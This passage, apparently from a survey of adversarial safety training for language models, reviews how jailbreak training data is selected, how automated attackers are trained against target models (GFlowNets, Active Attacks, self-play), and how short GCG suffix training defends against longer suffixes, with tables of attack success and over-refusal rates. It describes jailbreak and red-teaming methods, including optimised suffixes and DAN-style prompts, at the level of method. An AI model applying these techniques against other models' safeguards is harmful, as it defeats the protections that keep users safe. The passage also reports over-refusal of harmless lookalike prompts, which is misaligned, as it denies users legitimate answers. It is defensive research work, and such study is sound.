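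The third safety test, *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), is more independent, but it uses direct questions rather than a family of jailbreaks. Its 179 questions cover biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, and were chosen because they have no legitimate use. Every model trained on attacks complied less than 2% of the time, whichever half it was trained on, so the test can't separate the selection rules. It did show that training on ordinary, harmless prompts alone can have a side effect, as the 8B model's compliance rate rose from 1.1% to 6.8%.

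WildGuard, one of the three judges, was trained on the same kind of synthetic jailbreak. This probably makes it more accurate on these prompts, but it helped choose the training data and score the results, so any systematic error in its judgments could affect both. It was also the only judge of refusals.

Another limit is that a prompt's hardness depends on the model. Chang and colleagues found that their identically trained models failed on different jailbreaks, and that refusal rates on 50 random prompts were enough to identify, 98% of the time, which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from. Developers would need to measure hardness again for each new base model. At the scale of Gupta and colleagues' experiment, that would require generating 320,000 answers and making 960,000 judgements to pick about 1,200 prompts.

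### Cliff-as-a-Judge

Looking inside the model is a way to find difficult prompts with less compute. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They found that some appear to recognise a harmful request while thinking but then answer it anyway.

They measured this with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. For the activity vector $h_j$ at word-piece $j$, the refusal score is

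$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h_j)=\sigma(W^{\top}h_j+b).$$

The weights $W$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on 256 examples, using the activity at the end of the thinking, just before the answer. The probe predicted refusals with more than 95% accuracy on held-out examples.

They then applied the probe at every position. In poorly protected models, the score rose during the reasoning about a harmful request, levelled off, and fell sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed marker that ends the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. Models that resisted jailbreaks well showed little or no cliff.

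Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, ranks training prompts by the size of the fall,

$$\text{MS}=I-I',$$

where $I$ is the refusal score on the plateau and $I'$ is the score at the end. MS stands for misalignment score. The developer trains on the $k$ prompts with the largest values. The idea is that the model already has the right response in some form, so a few examples might be enough to stop it from being lost at the last moment.

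Suppose three prompts have plateau and final scores of 0.90 and 0.10, 0.90 and 0.85, and 0.15 and 0.10. The first has a misalignment score of 0.80 and ranks highest. The other two both score 0.05, although the model probably refuses the second and complies with the third. The method therefore doesn't distinguish between a prompt that the model handles well and one that it never recognised as harmful.

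This could be a serious weakness against unfamiliar jailbreaks. If a disguise works because the model represents the request as safe, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments, the refusal score stays low throughout and there is no cliff to detect. Selecting by hardness would include such a prompt as long as the model produced at least one safe answer in 64. Cliff-as-a-Judge seems better suited to repairing refusals that a model has partly learned, which is what Yin and colleagues designed it for.

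The probe's score may also partly reflect whether the text concerns something dangerous, because all the refusals in its training data were responses to harmful prompts and all the ordinary answers were responses to harmless ones. Still, the score evidently has some connection with the model's behaviour. Yin and colleagues found a small number of attention heads that pushed the score down, and disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

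### Seven hundred examples against forty thousand

Yin and colleagues compared four training sets drawn from about 40,000 WildJailbreak examples: the full collection, the cases that keyword rules flagged as unsafe, the cases that Llama Guard flagged, and 700 cases chosen by Cliff-as-a-Judge. They tested two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The JailbreakBench prompts in this test are direct harmful requests, while the WildJailbreak prompts are disguised.

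| Training set | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 selected examples, less than 2% of the data, stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded before. Training on the full set worked better, leaving attack success on WildJailbreak at 2% and 1%, compared with 6% for the 700 examples. The smaller set may still be a good choice for a developer who is short of computing time. The models trained on it also lost less accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The 7B model went from 45.4% to 44.7%, compared with 42.9%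 after full training.

But Yin and colleagues did not train on 700 random examples, so the table can't show whether the cliff contributed to the result. Each method used a different number of examples, and a small random set might also have stopped most of the attacks. It would probably have preserved general knowledge too, since training on 700 examples takes about 175 steps in their set-up, compared with 10,000 steps for 40,000 examples. Yin and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, and Gupta and colleagues' results show how misleading attack success can be without it.

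### How far a random sample can go

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, give some idea of what the missing comparison might look like. They trained two models on random samples of 2,400 examples from three safety datasets, and again on each full dataset. The datasets were WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples, and the two parts of TRIDENT, a synthetic collection, with 19,000 and 26,000.

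In five of the six comparisons, the random sample came within 2.5 percentage points of the full dataset on average safety. On Qwen3.5-9B, training on 2,400 random examples from WildJailbreak gave an average unsafe rate of 10.2%, compared with 10.1% for all 262,000. The exception was a Llama model trained on the same dataset, where the rates were 17.7% with the random sample and 10.8% with the full dataset. These results show that a small training set can perform well without any selection rule. They don't show how a random sample of 700 would have performed in Yin and colleagues' experiments, which used different models and training methods.

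Li and colleagues were themselves testing a selection rule, based on variety. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as biological weapons or copyright. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary instructions. The rule then builds the training set one prompt at a time, choosing

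$$x^*=\arg\max_x\frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|},$$

where $\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety-related features that the prompt would add to those already covered and $|x|$ is its length in words. Without the division, the rule would favour long prompts, which activate more features of every kind.

They used five methods to select 1,200 prompts from one part of TRIDENT. The figures are the share of test prompts that received an unsafe answer.

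| Selection | S-Eval jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | S-Eval direct requests | SALAD-Bench direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.3% | 19.7% | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Clusters of similar prompts | 24.4% | 17.8% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Fewest features | 26.4% | 21.8% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| Most features | 16.9% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Most features per word | 17.3% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 2.2% |

Choosing prompts to cover more features lowered jailbreak success by 7 to 10 points compared with random selection, whether or not the rule corrected for length. This is one of the clearer successes for any selection rule on jailbreaks. Clustering by general meaning barely helped, perhaps because it groups prompts by topic and vocabulary. Choosing prompts to cover as few features as possible did only slightly worse than random selection on jailbreaks and better on direct requests, so coverage can't be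 the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues did not report over-refusal for these five models, but another of their experiments suggests that it matters. They used the rule to choose 2,400 harmful prompts from the other part of TRIDENT and trained the Llama model on those alone. It handled 97.9% of harmful prompts safely and answered 43.5% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 97.7% and 48.0% after training on a random 2,400 from the same source. Random selection had left almost no room to improve safety, so the rule mainly made the model refuse more harmless prompts.

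The final dataset did much better, largely because half of it consists of harmless prompts that look unsafe. One model writes a harmless prompt, a safety classifier checks whether it looks unsafe, and a third model confirms that it is harmless. If the classifier rates the prompt safe, the first model writes a more alarming one. With these prompts included, the Llama model handled 95.6% of harmful prompts safely and answered 72.3% of the harmless ones.

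Lookalikes can also be chosen by difficulty. Gupta and colleagues ranked their attacks by difficulty but sampled their lookalikes at random from those the model had answered at least once. Ranking the lookalikes by how often the model refuses them might recover some of the helpfulness lost by training on hard attacks. This remains a guess, because Li and colleagues did not compare difficult lookalikes with an equal number of random ones.

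### Tests on families left out of training

None of these comparisons kept a whole attack family out of training. Two studies from 2026 did, though neither compared hard prompts with random ones.

*AttentionSwitch*, the defence that worked almost as well without any jailbreaks in its training data, also has versions trained on a single family of jailbreaks. Training only on jailbreaks written by people gave an average rejection rate of 98.3%, and training only on optimised suffixes gave 97.2%, both slightly higher than training on everything together. Over-refusal was also about a percentage point higher, at 11.1% and 11.4%. The averages include attacks from the family used in training, so they somewhat overstate performance on unseen attacks. Still, swapping one whole family for another had so little effect that the choice of prompts within a family is unlikely to matter much for this defence.

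Markasserithodi and colleagues found the opposite with *CHASE*. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, without showing it any existing jailbreaks, and collected about 800 of its rewrites. The target complied with all of them before training, so they were very hard prompts by Gupta and colleagues' measure. The researchers then trained the 8B Llama target on these rewrites, along with direct requests and ordinary harmless prompts, and tested it against five kinds of attack absent from its training, including persuasion, translation into less common languages, and automated searches that revise a prompt after each refusal.

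The average harmfulness score, which measures whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical model trained on one fixed attack family did not show the same broad protection. This supports collecting varied attacks, but doesn't show whether choosing the hardest prompts helped, because the experiment didn't compare them with a random selection of the attacker's rewrites.

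Protection also varied by attack family. The score fell by only 20% to 28% for PAIR, which revises its prompts each time the target refuses. It rose from 0.040 to 0.115 for translated requests on JailbreakBench, so training on hard English prompts seems to have slightly weakened refusals in other languages.

The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless instructions. Refusals increased on XSTest's dangerous-sounding prompts, mainly for fictional and role-play requests. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general tasks, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

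## Active Attacks: a curriculum made by retraining the target

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, like the one in *CHASE*, often find a few prompts that work and repeat them with small changes. These variations add little to a training set. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, tried to prevent this repetition by retraining the target to refuse each batch of successful prompts, so the attacker had to look for new ones.

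### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Let $s(x)$ be the average probability, according to a safety classifier, that the target's answer to prompt $x$ is harmful. An attacker trained only to maximise $s$ can do so by repeating its single best prompt. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained such an attacker against a small Gemma model using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. It ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. About 98% of its prompts worked on that Gemma model, but none worked on nine of the ten other models tested.

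Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from an ordinary language model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and train the attacker $p$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[s(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the attacker's distribution of prompts has moved from that of $p_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ gives more varied prompts, but *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it makes them much less effective, because an ordinary language model may be bad at writing attacks. To address this, the paper proposes a novelty reward that shrinks as the attacker repeats itself.

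Novelty rewards have had mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' tests, an attacker with a novelty reward found no working prompts against Gemma or Llama 2. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, such an attacker found many, but the printed examples all concern weaknesses in computer networks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the task instead. A language model first lists many different goals, and the attacker then learns to achieve each one, with a reward for using a different style or tactic from its earlier attempts.

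### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Lee and colleagues used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. In the version that Yun and colleagues adopted, the reward and the training loss are

$$R(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta},\qquad \mathcal{L}(x)=\big(\log p(x)+\log Z-\log R(x)\big)^2.$$

$Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward of all prompts. The loss is zero when $p(x)=R(x)/Z$, so a prompt with half the reward of another should appear half as often. This distribution is also the exact optimum of the penalised objective above, but the training method differs. A GFlowNet can keep learning from stored prompts that it no longer generates, which makes it less likely to forget them.

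GFlowNets are difficult to train. When Lee and colleagues attacked the small Gemma model, only 12% of their GFlowNet's prompts worked. They therefore saved the best prompts found during training and taught a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all equally. This raised the success rate to 85%, and between 23% and 77% of the prompts worked on the ten other models. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes GFlowNets as prone to unstable training and collapse, especially when the reward is noisy. Its version compares prompts in pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate $Z$.

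Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would rarely write the less successful attacks. Suppose requests for home addresses score $s=0.9$, requests about hacking score 0.8 and requests about self-harm score 0.3, and all three are equally likely under $p_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Yun and colleagues used, their rewards are in the ratio $e^9:e^8:e^3$. The attacker would spend 73% of its attempts on addresses, 27% on hacking and only 0.2% on self-harm.

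### Retraining the target between rounds

Active Attacks changes the rewards by changing the target:

1. Train the attacker against the current target for 1,000 steps, saving every prompt whose score reaches a threshold.
2. Instruct the target to refuse each saved prompt, and record its refusals.
3. Train the target to give those refusals without the instruction, using the prompts saved in all rounds so far.
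4. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and clear its store of past prompts.
5. Return to step 1.

If retraining lowers the scores for addresses and hacking to 0.05 but leaves self-harm at 0.3, self-harm's share of the attacker's attempts rises from 0.2% to 86%. The attacker starts with the attacks that work best, and the target's refusals then push it towards ones that work less often. Nobody has to score the prompts for difficulty or plan a schedule, as Cai and colleagues did for images. Without the reset, an attacker that had specialised in addresses might keep trying variations on them.

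"Easy" here means easy for the attacker. An attack that nearly always works is easy to find, but Gupta and colleagues would rank it among the hardest because they measure difficulty by how often the target fails. By their measure, the loop collects the hardest prompts first.

The easy-to-hard order affects only the collection of attacks, and the final model does not train on them in that order. After the last round, Yun and colleagues train an attacker to imitate the prompts from all the rounds, draw 1,024 prompts from it, and train the target on those together.

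### Results on four models

Yun and colleagues compared six ways of generating attacks on four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each method supplied 1,024 prompts for training the target, and the methods based on reinforcement learning had the same number of classifier queries. They then tested every trained target against prompts from all six generators and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The defence rate is the share of prompts that did not draw a harmful answer.

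The table gives averages over the four targets. It omits the test columns for the two simplest generators, whose prompts the untrained targets already resisted about 98% of the time, but the overall average includes those columns.

| Source of training prompts | REINFORCE attacks | Novelty-reward attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks prompts | Average, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 39.6% |
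| REINFORCE | 100.0% | 83.0% | 62.9% | 45.0% | 81.5% |
| Novelty reward | 86.6% | 100.0% | 60.8% | 51.5% | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 93.4% | 83.6% | 97.9% | 71.9% | 91.0% |
| Active Attacks | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The overall average defence rates, 99.7% for Active Attacks and 91.0% for GFlowNet alone, include each method's own prompts. A fairer comparison uses only the REINFORCE and novelty-reward attacks, which come from neither method. On those, the average was 99.6% after training with Active Attacks and 88.5% after training with GFlowNet.

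Active Attacks prompts worked slightly less often than GFlowNet prompts on the untrained targets (89% against 97%), but they made better training data. In the experiments with MART and DART, the strongest attacks were also not the most useful for training.

Some of these percentages rest on less evidence than 1,024 prompts would suggest. When an attacker has collapsed, its prompts are nearly identical, so the target tends to resist all or none of them. On Gemma, for example, the GFlowNet-trained target's defence rate against novelty-reward attacks was 66.67%, with a standard deviation of 47.14 points. Three seeds with defence rates of 100%, 100% and 0% would give the same figures.

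The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of retraining the target from that of resetting the attacker, because Active Attacks does both. Training several newly initialized GFlowNet attackers against an unchanged target would show how much of the gain comes from the resets.

Retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes to the 22 hours 34 minutes of attacker training, an increase of 5.8%. Prompt diversity levelled off after five rounds, which suggests that further rounds would add little with this attacker and classifier.

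Prompts found by attacking the smallest target also helped to train nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. These models' defence rates ranged from 97.5% to 99.4%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 99.3% with Active Attacks prompts and 70.5% with GFlowNet prompts. But the test prompts also came from attackers trained against the smallest target, so an attacker trained directly against the 70B model might find weaknesses that these prompts miss.

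### The 400-fold gain

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, one of the four base models, Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on Active Attacks prompts. The abstract of *Active Attacks* describes this as an improvement in "cross-attack success rates" from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times, although the two figures are for different attackers and different targets.

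| Base model | Active Attacks prompts on GFlowNet-trained model | GFlowNet prompts on Active Attacks-trained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% | about 450 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.80% | 0.00% | undefined |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.17% | 0.65% | 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.32% | 0.26% | 120 |

With 1,024 prompts and three seeds, 0.07% is about 2 successes in 3,072 prompts, so one more success would have reduced the ratio to about 320 and one fewer would have raised it to about 960. The figures in the first column are more informative. Models trained on GFlowNet prompts remained vulnerable to between a quarter and a third of the attacks that the new method found.

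### Short questions instead of jailbreaks

The experiments provide little evidence about established jailbreak families. The attackers could write at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too short for most role-play scripts or for a request followed by an optimised suffix. Typical prompts were direct questions, such as how to find someone's home address. Generators that all write short, plain requests may differ in subject but not much in technique, so attacks from a generator left out of training may still belong to a family seen in training.

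The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplied the attackers' reward and scored the final tests. The answers it scored were at most 30 tokens long, so they were often only the opening of a reply. Yun and colleagues tried a different classifier and still found effective attacks, but that experiment measured the attacker's success, not how well a retrained target was protected.

Some of the "successful" prompts were harmless. The paper's examples include a question about treating tetanus, a request to research Spain's laws against attacking people, and a request for a way to keep other users off one's own network. Training a model to refuse these would teach it to over-refuse. The problem could grow from round to round, because once the target refuses the harmful requests, the classifier's mistakes may make up a larger share of the prompts that still earn a reward.

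Yun and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. The Qwen model's scores on six general tests, including MMLU, barely changed, but those tests don't include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### How prompts can look more varied than they are

The usual measure of diversity converts each prompt into an embedding and averages the cosine distance between pairs. Embeddings change with any difference in wording or detail, so requests for a neighbour's address, a friend's location and a tourist's hotel room can lie some distance apart, although all three are attempts to locate a person. Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet prompts could score fairly well on this measure while falling mostly into one category of harm.

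They proposed a second measure, categorical distance. Llama Guard 2 assigns each prompt to one of 11 harm categories or to "not harmful", and two prompts have a distance of 0 if their categories match and 1 if they don't. If $p_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$, the average distance in a large set is approximately

$$D=1-\sum_c p_c^2.$$

A set of prompts entirely about privacy scores 0, and a set spread evenly over six categories scores about 0.83. Active Attacks found prompts in 6 of the 11 harm categories when attacking the Qwen model.

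Categorical distance counts "not harmful" as a category, so an attacker's set of prompts still scores 0.5 when half fail and the rest are all requests for addresses. Success rates therefore need to accompany categorical distance. The metric also ignores technique, so a role-play and a translation that are both requests for malware have a distance of 0.

Giving the attacker a list of known tactics can make its techniques more varied. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined harmful requests with tactics from the WildJailbreak project and trained a small network to predict which combinations would work. To limit repetition, they never reused a successful combination. Across 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. Adaptive selection succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to explore widely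 and 45.0% when set to pursue what had worked. This is good evidence that adaptive selection finds more attacks in the same number of attempts, but the researchers did not test whether those attacks make better training data.

### Training the attacker and target together

Other researchers update the attacker and defender continuously instead of in separate rounds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers it as the defender. The attacker also gains reward when the defender refuses a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

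Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game, in which a plain refusal earns the defender 0, an unsafe answer earns it less, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. At an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives no unsafe answers. The defender can always secure 0 by refusing, so its average reward must be at least 0. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium. The guarantee depends on how the reward model scores safety, and real training may not reach an equilibrium.

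Practical results support training the attacker against a target that changes. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, by an embedding-based measure, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed model. The latter attacker settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained separate attacker and defender models using a method called AdvGame. They started from plain requests and tested the defender on attacks developed outside AdvGame. DAN is a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts that tell the model to act as if it had no rules. TAP is a branching variant of PAIR, and GCG optimises suffixes. Every row of the table except the last shows attack success.

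| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
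| Harmless lookalikes answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

AdvGame's results are much better evidence about unfamiliar jailbreaks than the Active Attacks experiments. GCG is the clearest case of an unseen family, because AdvGame's attacker wrote only readable prompts. GCG's success fell by more than half on Qwen and by 43% on Llama. The WildJailbreak result is less independent, because Paulus and colleagues used some of that collection's jailbreaks for validation. The attacker might also have reinvented role-play during training, which would make DAN more familiar than it seems.

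The benefits varied greatly between the two models. AdvGame cut DAN's success by 26 points on Qwen but by only 7 on Llama. The share of harmless lookalike prompts that Llama answered also fell by 29 points. On XSTest, however, the same Llama model answered slightly more harmless prompts than before, so a single test can miss over-refusal.

Paulus and colleagues also trained Qwen against an attacker that learned to use the right output format but not to improve its attacks. Attacks then succeeded 16.6% of the time on WildJailbreak and 15.0% on DAN, compared with 8.5% and 10.3% when the attacker kept learning. The fixed attacker still produced more than 80% of the reduction in attack success on both tests. Other design choices had larger effects. For example, when the judge scored answers individually instead of comparing them in pairs, attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%.

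A few other self-play systems show similar gains and limits. The defender in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) trained on new attacks in each round. Attacks outside the system's list of techniques succeeded against it 15.0% of the time, compared with 21.9% against SafeDecoding, an existing defence. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) selects by difficulty, returning to prompts on which the model keeps failing. The paper notes that the starting requests and the base model's inventiveness still limit the variety of attacks.

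Retraining the target does not always keep an attacker varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained an attacker alone and then updated it in alternation with a Qwen2.5 7B defender. The attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings, and two methods for making its word choice less predictable did not fix this, possibly because the attacker kept its learned behavior from one update to the next. Active Attacks instead starts each round with a fresh attacker.

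Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the success rate of attacks on the trained defender from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, but only from 25.7% to 24.0% on DAN. The defender also answered fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 88.8% instead of 95.6%. These scores aren't directly comparable with AdvGame's because the two teams scored the tests differently. The same untrained Qwen model answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts in one evaluation and 82.4% in the other.

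Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of attacks explains the weak result on DAN. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies or adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training.

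## Short adversarial suffixes as training for long ones

Self-play and retraining widen the range of attacks in a training set. A developer who has settled on one attack family still has to decide how strong its examples should be, because stronger attacks usually take more computing time to make. Optimised suffixes are convenient for studying this choice because their length is easy to vary and longer ones tend to be stronger.

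Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes with a length on the order of $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to protect a model against suffixes with a length on the order of $M$. They prove a version of this for a very simple transformer and test it on chatbots.

Their main attack is GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient. Given a harmful request $x$ and the opening $y$ of a compliant reply, such as "Sure, here is a guide", it looks for the suffix $s$ of $m$ tokens that minimises

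$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus s),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The search starts from arbitrary tokens. At each step it uses the model's gradient to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best. A longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom but makes every step more expensive.

### A regression problem in place of a chatbot

The proof concerns a transformer that does linear regression from examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) followed by the number 4, the model should answer 12, because each second number is three times the first. In general, each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, its label is $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ for some hidden weights $w$, and the right answer for the final input $x_q$ is $w\cdot x_q$. The weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the $N$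 examples.

The attacker adds $M$ more examples after the first $N$ and corrupts their inputs but not their labels. For instance, changing (2, 6) to (1, 6) changes the implied multiplier from three to six. No input may move by more than a distance $\epsilon$. This limit represents the limited vocabulary from which a real attacker must choose tokens. It is necessary because without it, replacing a single example can make a linear transformer give any answer the attacker wants, as Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*.

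A linear transformer leaves out the step that makes ordinary attention nonlinear, so its behaviour is simple enough to write down. When the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the trained model in Fu and colleagues' analysis predicts

$$\hat{y}=a\cdot\frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

With clean examples, the average of $y_ix_i$ is close to $w$, so the sum gives roughly the right answer. Training sets the number $a$, which determines how much weight the model gives that estimate.

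### Where the square root comes from

Each corrupted example can push the prediction by a limited amount, so $M_{\text{test}}$ of them can push it by an amount roughly proportional to $a\,M_{\text{test}}$, as long as they are few compared with the clean examples. Training on $M_{\text{train}}$ corrupted examples teaches the model to protect itself by lowering $a$:

$$a=\frac{1}{\gamma+\epsilon^2d\,M_{\text{train}}^2/(N+M_{\text{train}})^2},$$

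where $\gamma$ is a little above 1 if $N$ is large compared with $d$. Once the second term in the denominator dominates, $a$ falls in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. The attacker's push is then proportional to $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}^2$, and the squared error it causes is proportional to

$$\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}.$$

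Doubling the number of corrupted examples in training therefore offsets a fourfold increase at test time. Fu and colleagues' general result is that the average error under attack is at most

$$C_1\,d+C_2\,\frac{d^2}{N}+C_3\,N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4},$$

where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants that the result doesn't specify. The result assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt and that $\epsilon$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$. It also applies to a simplified form of training, which minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself.

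### Why 10 is no guarantee against 100

"On the order of $\sqrt{M}$" allows any fixed multiple, so for $M=100$, training lengths of 5, 10 and 30 all qualify. The theorem describes how the required length grows with $M$. If a length is adequate against 100 corrupted examples, twice that length should work about as well against 400.

The table shows how much the constants in the full bound matter. It assumes 100 clean examples, 20 numbers per input, $\epsilon=\sqrt{20}$ and 100 corrupted examples at test time.

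| Corrupted examples in training | Upper bound on error | Trust in the examples, $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,802 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 951 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 240 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 67 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 44 | 0.03 |

Training on 10 corrupted examples lowers the bound almost twelvefold, but training on 20 or 40 lowers it much further. The result also depends on the length of the clean prompt, through the factor $N^2$. With 1,000 clean examples instead of 100, training on 10 corrupted ones would lower the bound only from 206 to 194.

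The last column shows a more basic weakness, which is that the model becomes robust by discounting all its examples, including the uncorrupted ones. After training on 10 corrupted examples, its answers to a clean prompt would average about 22% of their correct size. A model that ignored the prompt and always answered zero would have an average error of 10 under any attack, yet the bound here is never below 40. The theorem therefore limits the damage an attacker can do but doesn't show that the model remains useful. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the adversarial training objective.

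The proof covers only a one-layer linear transformer doing regression, although Fu and colleagues' conference slides describe the result as a bound for adversarially trained language models. The evidence for chatbots therefore comes from the experiments.

### Training and testing five chatbots

Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each training run used GCG suffixes of one fixed length, either 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They then attacked every trained model with suffixes of eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens. They used 100 harmful requests for the test and counted an attack as a success if a judge found any of ten responses harmful.

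They used four suffix attacks besides GCG. BEAST builds its suffix one token at a time, AmpleGCG uses a model trained to write suffixes, and GCQ and AutoDAN run their own searches. GCG was stronger in testing than in training, with 500 search steps instead of 150.

A run made 125 updates, each on 8 jailbreaks and 56 ordinary instructions, so it needed 1,000 suffixes. Finding each suffix took 150 steps with 64 candidate replacements per step, so a run evaluated 9.6 million candidates. Shortening the suffix reduces the text in each evaluation but not the number of evaluations. If the request and target reply took up 60 tokens, replacing a 120-token suffix with a 20-token one would cut the total by a little over half, from 180 tokens to 80. Training on perturbed embeddings avoids the token search, and Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs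 via In-context Learning Theory*, did it in about 15 minutes per model of this size.

Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including against attacks with 120 tokens. To test the theory more directly, Fu and colleagues measured the correlation between attack success and the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, using 48 combinations of lengths for each model and attack.

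| Model | Correlation, GCG attacks | Correlation, BEAST attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |

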